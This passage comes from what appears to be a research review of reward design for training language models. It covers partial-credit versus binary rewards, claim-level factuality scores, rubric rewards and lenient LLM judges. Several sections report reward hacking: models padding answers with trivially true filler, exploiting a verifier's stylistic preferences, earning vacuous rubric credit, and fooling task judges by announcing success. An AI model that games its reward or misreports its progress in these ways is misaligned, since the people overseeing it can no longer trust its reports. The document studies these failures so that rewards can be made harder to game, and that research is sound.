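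Verma trained another agent on F1 alone. It made more and more searches without improving its answers, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. In the one F1 run that Jayadas and colleagues trained for a full pass through the data, searches and other tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question while accuracy rose. Training on F1 has been followed by silence, pointless searching and steady improvement in different runs, so it is hard to attribute any of these outcomes to the reward alone.

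### When a strict reward gives too little signal

The case for partial credit is strongest on tasks where a model almost never succeeds. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a binary reward and eight attempts per problem. In about 70% of the training steps, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. The average reward in the other steps was 0.48.

A model can start learning from very few successes, however. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that a success rate of 0.09% was enough to get training started with a binary reward in a rare programming language. Each training step used 128 attempts, so a working program would appear about once in nine steps. Partial credit could avoid much of that wasted computing time, provided the model doesn't learn to collect it without writing programs that work.

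Tao and colleagues designed a reward called HERO to prevent this. A strict checker first sorts the answers to a mathematics problem into right and wrong. A reward model then ranks the answers within each group. In one setting, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If the checker is accurate, a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one, however polished it is. A vague answer that the checker rejects scores at most 0.05, so a specific answer scores higher on average whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

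Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 2,000 problems at a time and tested on problems with easily checked answers and on problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The scores are percentages.

| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easily checked | Binary checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easily checked | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
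| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Binary checker only | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

When the checker worked well, the binary reward beat the reward model alone, and HERO, which combines the two, beat both. Training on the binary reward from a checker that often failed to recognise right answers left the model slightly below its starting score of 48.2 on the easily checked tests. HERO also had the highest averages with a second, weaker model. Some of its advantage comes from a separate feature that gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Removing that feature lowers HERO's score from 62.0 to 60.8.

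Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones. On a set of 250 hard-to-check problems, accuracy was 62.2% with no ranking, 65.2% with only the right answers ranked, 68.4% with only the wrong ones ranked and 73.2% with both. This directly supports partial credit, since it means a model can learn from the difference between worse and better wrong answers.

The amount of credit also mattered. When Tao and colleagues trained on easily checked problems and widened the range for wrong answers from ±0.05 to ±0.2, accuracy on the easily checked tests fell from 62.0% to 59.4%, the same as with no ranking. On a mixture of easy and hard-to-check problems, the best range was ±0.1. They measured only accuracy, so HERO's answers may also have become more uniform or more cautious in tone.

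## Credit for each correct claim in long answers

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. Researchers who train models to write such answers accurately often reward the share of claims that are correct. In theory, both this reward and a binary reward for making no false claims favour saying less. When one experiment trained the same model with each reward, the partial-credit reward made answers more general and less useful, while the binary reward mostly removed errors. But the two rewards differed in other ways, and several experiments suggest that those differences matter at least as much as partial credit.

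### How a claim-level reward works

VeriScore, a standard measure, has three steps. A language model splits the response into short claims that someone could look up, such as "She was born in Lyon." Software then searches for documents about each claim. Finally, a language model uses the search results to label each claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported, so an inconclusive claim lowers it as much as a contradicted one. The original software took about two minutes per response, too slow for training, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a version that takes less than five seconds.

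Hedging can affect which claims are extracted in the first step. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) told the model that extracts claims to include a claim phrased with "may be" if documents or user reports support it, but to leave out pure speculation. Taken literally, this means that "She may have been born in Lyon" raises the score if she was born there, and doesn't count if no source has suggested it. The extracting model is given only the prompt and the response, so it has to rely on its own knowledge to apply this rule, and the actual benefit of hedging may be small.

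### Partial credit and a binary reward on the same model

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on real user prompts that call for factual answers. One run used VeriScore as the reward. The other used a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A verifier model compares the whole response with passages from web pages, and the response earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. They repeated both runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

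The error rate in the table is the percentage of claims in long answers that the evidence didn't support, averaged over two sets of questions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to estimate how highly people would rate an answer, and IFEval checks whether a response follows explicit instructions.

| Model | Training reward | Error rate | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
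| Qwen3-8B | None | 61.9 | 54.7 | 18.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary | 37.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.2 | 41.7 | 12.6 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriScore | 46.9 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary | 37.7 | 43.0 | 12.5 | 84.7 |

On the larger model, both rewards removed at least a third of the errors, but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and the binary reward lowered it by only 0.8. Chen and colleagues explain that models can exploit VeriScore by adding true information that doesn't address the question, or by replacing details with high-level statements that are trivially true. In their example, the VeriScore-trained model's answer is more superficial than the binary-trained model's answer to the same prompt.

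These are the kind of generic answers that the claim about partial credit predicts. However, the only evidence that they became more common is a set of examples, and the AlpacaEval score shows only that the judge liked the answers less. The loss was also much smaller on Qwen3-4B, at 3.3 points.

The binary reward also shortened answers, but it mostly removed false claims. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. "She was an actress" and an exact date of birth each count as one correct claim, so the count could hide a shift from specific facts to general ones. The steady AlpacaEval score suggests there was no large shift on everyday prompts.

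### What else differed between the two rewards

VeriScore requires evidence for a claim, while the binary reward only requires that nothing contradicts it. A true but obscure detail that doesn't appear in the search results therefore lowers the VeriScore but leaves the binary reward unchanged. This difference could push a model trained on VeriScore toward well-documented generalities even without partial credit.

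Chen and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps because performance on other tasks was declining, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. The shorter training may explain part of the gap in error rates, but it can't explain the loss of quality, which would probably have been worse with more steps.

Chen and colleagues tested three variants that change one or two of these features:

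- The first gave a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether VeriScore reached 0.5. Quality still fell, so making the reward binary wasn't enough to prevent the damage. This is a lenient binary reward, though, since a response can earn full credit with half of its claims unsupported.
- The second kept partial credit but rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted. The model wrote true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Dropping the demand for supporting evidence wasn't enough either.
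- The third kept the binary reward's verifier but had it rate the response from 0 to 10. The model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles.

The third variant is the closest to a clean test of partial credit, because the verifier still judged the whole response at once. But its scale measured how confident the verifier was that the response contained no error, rather than how much of it was correct. The verifier was supposed to give a response with one clear error a 3 or 4. The result is therefore evidence against this rating scale, and only indirectly against credit for each correct claim.

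The binary reward could also lead the model to write brief, uninformative answers. This happened, and the model's AlpacaEval score fell, when the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model, had a weight of 0.001. Tripling the weight prevented it. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the test was presumably on Qwen3-4B, for which the researchers chose 0.003. The reward itself favours uninformative answers, because the verifier is instructed not to count missing information as an error.

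For short questions, the binary reward gives "I don't know" the same full credit as a right answer. The safe answer therefore earns *c* = 1 in the earlier threshold, and a model that only maximized its reward would abstain whenever it was less than certain. VeriScore has no such rule, so comparing the two rewards is a poor test of whether partial credit encourages caution. After binary training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and its right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, the model was as accurate as before (20.6%, against 20.2%), so training had made it abstain more often without reducing its knowledge.

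### A stricter binary reward

The thresholded VeriScore does not show what happens when every claim must have support. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied that requirement to long answers, training Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B without a KL penalty. To discourage bare answers, they deducted 0.2 from responses that answered the question without extra detail.

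They report the average number of claims and the percentage that were correct, which together give the number of correct claims. The figures below are for their preferred version of the method.

| Test | Model | Claims before | Correct before | Claims after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FactScore) | Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Biographies (FactScore) | MiMo-7B | 19.7 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
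| General topics (LongFact) | Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 20.3 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| General topics (LongFact) | MiMo-7B | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Questions about a supplied text (FACTS Grounding) | Qwen3-4B | 8.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Questions about a supplied text (FACTS Grounding) | MiMo-7B | 14.2 | 12.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, training mainly removed errors, as Chen and colleagues found. It removed between a quarter and more than half of the correct claims on the other two tests, where most of the original claims were true. Chen and colleagues' claim counts also came from biographies, so they may show the binary reward at its best.

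The deduction for bare answers was too small to stop the model from drifting toward them. A bare answer that is certain to be correct earns 0.8, so a rich answer is worth writing only if it has more than an 80% chance of being free of errors. With 20 independent claims, the model would need to be about 99% sure of each one.

The trained Qwen3-4B also refused to answer about 30% of the biography questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the short questions in the same training run, where "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. They didn't train a model on the share of correct claims, so their experiment can't be used to compare the two kinds of reward. It does show that models can learn to leave out true and useful information even when they get no partial credit for individual claims.

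### Adding detail and relevance to partial credit

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* tests partial credit with extra terms that are meant to prevent empty or irrelevant answers. If a response has *T* claims and *F* of them are supported, the reward is:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

The first term is close to the share of supported claims. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. In the third, *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

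Adding 1 to *T* avoids division by zero when a response makes no claims. It also stops the first term from favouring a one-claim answer, since one supported claim earns 0.5 and nine earn 0.9. If all *n* claims in a response are supported, another claim raises the expected score when its chance of being supported is above *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 50% after one claim and 90% after nine. A claim that is certain to be supported always raises the score, so this term favours adding trivial but true claims.

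The researchers tried several weights on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the table, the win rate is how often a stronger judge, GPT-4o, preferred the answers to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
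| Share and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When the reward was only the share of claims that were supported, answers contained more supported claims than before, but GPT-4o judged them worse. The problem was relevance. In an early experiment, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this worse, because a model can easily add supported claims by stating general facts.

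Adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. This is the best evidence that partial credit for claims need not make answers worse, although the relevance term is itself binary and no people rated the answers. Chen and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward without a term for detail or relevance, so they compared against a version that these results had already shown to be flawed.

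Choosing training examples by their share of supported claims also did harm. The researchers had the original model write ten responses to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest share. The fine-tuned model gave 17.5 supported claims per answer, down from 23.5. Preference training on pairs that differed in this share then produced a win rate of 37.8%, lower than with reinforcement learning on the share alone. Neither stage used a reward during training, so part of the harm comes from the measure itself.

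The relevance term may also be too weak. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward of this form, called FactGRPO, and reports that the reward rises with the number of true claims that don't address the prompt. About two fifths of long answers contained such filler, whichever training method produced them, so partial credit isn't the only source. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes crediting only content that is both necessary and correct, and combining this with a coverage score.

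### The same two rewards on five models

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with each reward and included the detail and relevance terms in the VeriScore version. They scored answers by combining precision (the share of claims that are supported) with coverage (the number of supported claims relative to an expected number). The average scores for the two rewards differed by at most 0.7 points on every model.

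This suggests that the two rewards are about equally good once partial credit comes with the extra terms, but the Qwen results are a weak test. Qwen3-8B's precision was 60.2% before training, 60.3% after VeriScore training and 62.7% after binary training, a much smaller improvement than Chen and colleagues reported. Side effects are unlikely to appear if training hardly changes the model. Llama-3.1-8B changed more, but neither reward made it more cautious. Its coverage rose from 67.7% to about 81% with both rewards while its precision stayed near 63%, so it gave more correct claims and more false ones.

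Luo and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, calibration-aware generation, which teaches a model to mark which parts of its reasoning are reliable and write its answer from those parts. They used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the model's answer, keeping what came from reliable steps and softening or removing the rest. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers. They then trained smaller models further to imitate a larger one that had learned the method.

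Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8% but lowered its coverage from 79.4% to 73.1%. The extra round raised coverage to 76.8%, with precision at 69.7%. Across the three Qwen models, the method made answers 56% to 63% shorter. Coverage stops rising once an answer contains the expected number of correct claims, so the drop in coverage can understate how much useful detail was lost. Fine-tuning on examples can make answers much shorter and more selective without rewarding the model for its own answers.

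The answers got shorter when the researchers randomly changed reliable labels to unreliable, and longer when they changed unreliable labels to reliable. What the model said therefore depended on its own estimates of reliability, which is closer to justified caution than to a generic safe answer.

### Hedges in image captions

These experiments on written answers measured errors, length and quality, but not how often the models hedged. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports hedging rates for a model that writes long image captions. During training, a judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks them against the image. The reward falls with the number and severity of the errors the judge finds. False details count most, omissions less and problems of style least.

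A captioning model can avoid some of these errors by writing "a blue or black jacket" instead of choosing a colour. The judge's instructions treat this as an error if the image clearly shows the colour. The penalty mentioned earlier for phrases such as "possibly", "seems", "hard to tell" and "X or Y" also discourages this. It exempts one hedge per 90 words, and each additional hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five additional hedges reduce it by 39%.

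The researchers trained the model with and without this penalty. With it, the model hedged less without making noticeably more errors. Captions contained 0.89 hedging phrases per 100 words with the penalty and 1.75 without it, or about two rather than four in a 250-word caption. They averaged 1.52 false details with the penalty and 1.60 without it, and 0.80 missing facts with it and 0.76 without it.

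This result has two limits. The evaluation counted the same phrases as the penalty, so the model may have switched to vague wording that neither counts. The comparison also leaves out the model's hedging rate before reinforcement learning, so it shows that a penalty can reduce hedging, but not that partial credit caused the hedging.

*ClaimDiff-RL* also compares two forms of partial credit. When the judge rated each caption from 0 to 10 without seeing a reference, the model learned to write short captions that omitted more facts. Its score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1. With a reward based on differences from the reference caption, the same score rose to 49.8. For the overall rating, the judge was instructed to penalize false details more than omissions, which itself encourages saying less.

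The researchers also made the captions more or less cautious by adjusting the severity weights. When all errors counted equally, captions averaged 2.18 false details and 0.49 missing facts. With the heaviest weights on severe errors, they averaged 1.32 false details and 0.92 missing facts. All of these rewards gave partial credit, so the difference in caution came from the size of the penalty for a false detail relative to the penalty for an omission.

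## Rubrics and lenient judges

A rubric reward is only as accurate as the judge's decisions about which criteria a response meets. The third premise requires graders used in practice to reward answers with little content, and at least two inexpensive judges often do. But lenient judges also accept firm claims that are false, and most criteria reward a response for including more content. The clearest effect of rubric training so far is longer answers with more claims, which is nearly the opposite of hedging.

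### How one wrong award can reverse an update

A patient with a stent asks a model how often they need follow-up visits and whether this depends on where they live. One criterion in the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model replies only that guidelines differ across regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this error vacuous credit, which means that a response gets credit for a criterion without containing the required content.

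To see how such an award affects training, suppose the rubric gives 4 points for asking for the location, 4 for giving a checkup interval and 2 for saying that guidelines differ. The reward is the points earned divided by 10. The table shows four sampled responses, first with correct judgments and then with the judge wrongly awarding response A the location points.

| Response | What it contains | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage |
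|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guidelines differ | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| B | Asks for location, guidelines differ | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| C | Checkup interval | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| D | Checkup interval | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The error turns A's advantage from negative to positive, so the update makes the vague answer more likely and makes C and D less likely, even though they told the patient how often to go. If the judge wrongly awards a share δ of the total weight to one response in a group of *n*, that response's advantage rises by δ(1 − 1/*n*) and every other response's advantage falls by δ/*n*. With 16 responses, a wrong award of 0.4 can turn a response's advantage positive if its correct value is between −0.375 and 0.

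If the judge credited all four responses with asking for the location, the criterion would add 0.4 to every reward and cancel out of the advantages. A would be below average again, but B would gain nothing from having asked. Leniency therefore favours vague answers only when the judge applies it to some responses in a group and not others, or when it gives a missing element as much credit as a real one.

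Fan and Yoon's formula avoids one way of rewarding empty responses. It subtracts the credit for faults avoided, so an empty response earns 0 instead of the 0.25 it earned in the earlier example, where the rubric had three desired properties and one fault.

### What judges credit after the content is gone

Fan and Yoon measured vacuous credit with a deletion test. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training, each in two ways. One edit removed everything needed to meet a particular criterion and left the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. Two small judges then scored the original and edited versions.

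| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without the generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some awards disappear after any edit, so the difference between the columns matters more than either column alone. Removing the required content reduced awards by only 11 points more than removing filler did with the older judge, and by 25 points more with the newer one. Some of the 1,000 responses may have lacked the content even before the edit. Awards to those responses would be just as undeserved, but the figures would then partly reflect how many such responses the sample contained.

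Whether this makes vagueness the best policy depends on how often the judge credits specific statements that are wrong, which the test did not measure. Suppose a generic statement earns credit 70% of the time and a correct specific one always does. If wrong specific statements earn nothing, being specific earns more on average only when the statement is more than 70% likely to be correct. If the judge credits half of the wrong ones, the threshold drops to 40%.

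Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, using each small judge in turn to grade the answers. A panel of three stronger models scored the trained model's answers to separate prompts and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. With either judge, the training reward rose while the panel's scores fell. An audit found vacuous credit throughout training, but Fan and Yoon describe it as persistent rather than growing, so it may explain only part of the widening gap.

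### The same training with a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two judges in otherwise identical runs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

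| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical criteria wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected | 10.3% / 6.8% | 4.8% / 3.2% |
| Science criteria wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected | 19.8% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.4% |
| New medical credits the panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New science credits the panel rejected | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
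| Highest HealthBench score after medical training | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| Final HealthBench score after medical training | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The untrained model scored 0.214 on HealthBench, so training with the weak judge still improved it, although the model lost about a fifth of that gain by the end. Fan and Yoon's panel scores fell overall with the same judge. The two experiments, which used different models, data and scoring rules, together suggest that a lenient judge limits improvement and sometimes reverses it.

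Rejected credits rose by about as much when the researchers repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the rise doesn't seem to be specific to small models.

A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 32.9% of cases, the criterion required two things and the response had only one. In 21.1%, the response was on the right topic but lacked the exact claim, and in 17.9%, the judge inferred a claim that the response never made. A generic answer could exploit the last two mistakes, which account for 39% of the total. The most common mistake favors incomplete answers rather than generic ones. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

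The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members all scored 79 to 82 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. So experts would probably see a smaller difference between the two judges than the panel did.

### Criteria that only reward presence

Training with an accurate judge can still make answers worse if the rubric leaves out what matters. The researchers gave the panel pairs of medical answers, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

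| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for judging without a rubric favoured short answers. Judges were to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No humans compared the answers, so the 78.4% may overstate how many users would prefer the original model.

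The likely cause is that most criteria check only whether something is present, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the training rubrics, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Adding a claim might therefore earn credit and seldom loses any, as with any reward for coverage that doesn't penalize errors. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

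The researchers report how often the model met each kind of criterion before and after training. Multiplying each change by that kind's share of the total weight gives its contribution to the overall rise of 13.5 percentage points.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
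| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Topics mentioned | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Absence of faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.2 |

Safety disclaimers rose the most, which gives some support to the claim about partial credit, since advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical question. But disclaimers account for only about a fifth of the rise, while specific statements account for nearly half. The model mainly learned to say more, and much of what it added was specific enough to be wrong.

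When the researchers compared checkpoints on the same prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than less careful ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain the model on a better-balanced rubric in this experiment.

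### How lenient judges are on whole tasks

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of 27 models with human labels on 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers and phones. The models judged whether each agent had completed its task. Two thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks that a model accepted as complete. The models wrongly accepted about three failures for every success they wrongly rejected, and the ratio was about two to one for the strongest judges. Because 57% of the recordings were failures, a judge that was equally likely to misjudge a failure or a success would still show a ratio of about 1.3 to one.

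In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to accept or reject 650 charts that AI systems had edited or reproduced. Experts had judged about half of the charts acceptable.

| Task | Judge | Good work accepted | Bad work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Computer use | GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Computer use | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% |
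| Chart editing | Average of 26 models | 81.7% | 41.8% |
| Chart editing | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 64.0% |
| Chart reproduction | Average of 26 models | 74.7% | 50.3% |
| Chart reproduction | GPT-5.2 | 64.7% | 83.7% |

Leniency is common, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rejected good work more often than they accepted bad work. The chart averages also include small, older models, one of which accepted every reproduction, so a developer who chose a judge carefully would do better than these averages suggest. Training a model as a critic does not guarantee that it will be strict. LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 72.2% of the edited charts, while the model it was built from accepted 48.7%.

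Sun and colleagues looked for the source of the leniency by changing what the judges could see. Changing the screenshots altered 5–7% of the verdicts, while removing the agent's written account of its thoughts and actions altered 22.7%. The judges relied heavily on that account, so an agent could fool them by announcing success. This kind of leniency rewards firm false claims and gives a model no reason to hedge. An agent that honestly reported an unfinished task would presumably earn less.

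Judges that score on a scale can also err by avoiding the highest and lowest scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a screening task for cognitive impairment, in which patients draw a clock and clinicians score it from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Overall, 34.0% of its scores erred toward the middle, compared with 25.6% for an image model trained on scored drawings. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst.

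A judge that avoids the extremes of a 0-to-5 scale helps safe answers that score above the midpoint and hurts those that score below it. Suppose the judge turns every 0 into a 1 and every 5 into a 4, and a risky answer deserves either 5 or 0. If a safe answer earns 3, the risky one needs a 67% chance of success to match it on average, instead of the 60% it would need with accurate scores. If the safe answer earns 2, the required chance falls from 40% to 33%.

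The pattern also varies by task. When Sun and colleagues asked judges to rate how well successful agents had followed the user's intent, the judges gave almost everything the top rating.

### Judges that mark down doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding words of doubt to an answer usually lowered its score, which is evidence that judges don't reward hedging itself. The researchers took answers to factual questions, added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the facts, and asked five judges to compare each answer with a reference. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

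| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, with doubt | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Four of the five judges were less likely to give credit to answers that expressed doubt, whether the answers were right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, gave doubtful answers slightly more credit in both cases. A model trained on the other four judges' verdicts would do best by sounding sure, however confident it was. Doubtful wording barely affected human judges, who agreed with the correct labels on 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of doubtful ones.

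The effect was much larger in a direct comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger model won 58.6% of the time when both wrote plainly, but only 22.8% when its answers expressed doubt. The same judge had accepted nearly as many correct answers that expressed doubt as plain ones when it graded each one alone against a reference. Wording may matter more when a judge compares two answers without a reference. Rubric grading usually scores one response at a time, which should make the penalty smaller.

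All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and they differed too much from one another for us to assume that newer judges behave the same way. The benchmarks by Sun and colleagues and Wu and colleagues cover judges from 2025 and 2026, but they vary the quality of the work, not how it expresses doubt. It is therefore unclear whether current judges still mark down hedge words.

A judge can penalise hedge words and still reward generic content, which doesn't need them. For example, "Guidelines differ across regions" is firm and true but doesn't answer a specific question. A judge with both biases would favour confident generalities over a specific answer with an honest qualification. Training against such a judge could reduce hedge words while making answers less informative. However, no experiment described here has shown both biases in the same judge. Researchers could test for them by writing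 four versions of each answer, with and without the required content and with and without words of doubt, and having one judge score them all.

### Repairing the judge, the rubric and the reward

Fan and Yoon's remedy, MetaRubric, ties credit to evidence in the response. The judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. The vague stent answer would earn 0 for the location criterion, even if the judge considered that criterion satisfied, because it contains no question about location.

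MetaRubric rewrites ambiguous criteria during training, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps missing. For most tasks, a small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the response. This rewards responses that contain facts the reader can recover.

Fan and Yoon compared this with ordinary GRPO and variants such as Dr. GRPO, which normalizes updates differently. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, and HealthBench-Hard is a difficult part of HealthBench.

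| Model | Training | PubMedQA accuracy | HealthBench-Hard accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 72.40 | 10.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dr. GRPO | 76.60 | 13.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | MetaRubric | 78.40 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 70.00 | 7.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dr. GRPO | 76.40 | 9.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | MetaRubric | 76.80 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | GRPO | 51.60 | 13.07 |
| Gemma-e2b | Dr. GRPO | 70.80 | 14.94 |
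| Gemma-e2b | MetaRubric | 72.00 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO every time, but Dr. GRPO achieved most of that gain by changing the optimizer. Removing the evidence checks from MetaRubric lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard by only 1.22 points. Keeping them but freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.17 points, which left the model below ordinary GRPO. Evidence checks alone therefore don't explain the improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run. Fan and Yoon also didn't repeat the deletion test with the new scoring method, so it is unknown how much the method reduces vacuous credit.

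*Eat Your Precision* uses a reward designed to discourage padding. A grader splits the response into units of about one sentence and matches them to the criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, which the matching units share, so five sentences that repeat one idea get a fifth of a point each. Precision is the fraction of units that are factually correct and have enough credit to count as necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

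Suppose a response covers 60% of the rubric in ten sentences, four of which are necessary and correct. If the reward is the equally weighted harmonic mean of coverage and the share of sentences that are necessary and correct, the response earns 0.48. Adding five sentences of filler lowers this reward to 0.37, while a reward for coverage alone would stay at 0.60.

This remedy had a large effect in tests with the same base model and medical training data as the comparison of weak and strong judges. With a standard coverage reward, the trained model's answers beat the original model's on only 10.6% of prompts. Adding the precision term raised this to 68.0%, and the answers covered about as much of the rubric but were 2.6 times shorter. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The judge again used instructions that favour short, accurate answers, though the researchers report that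 the trained model also beat the original with other instructions.

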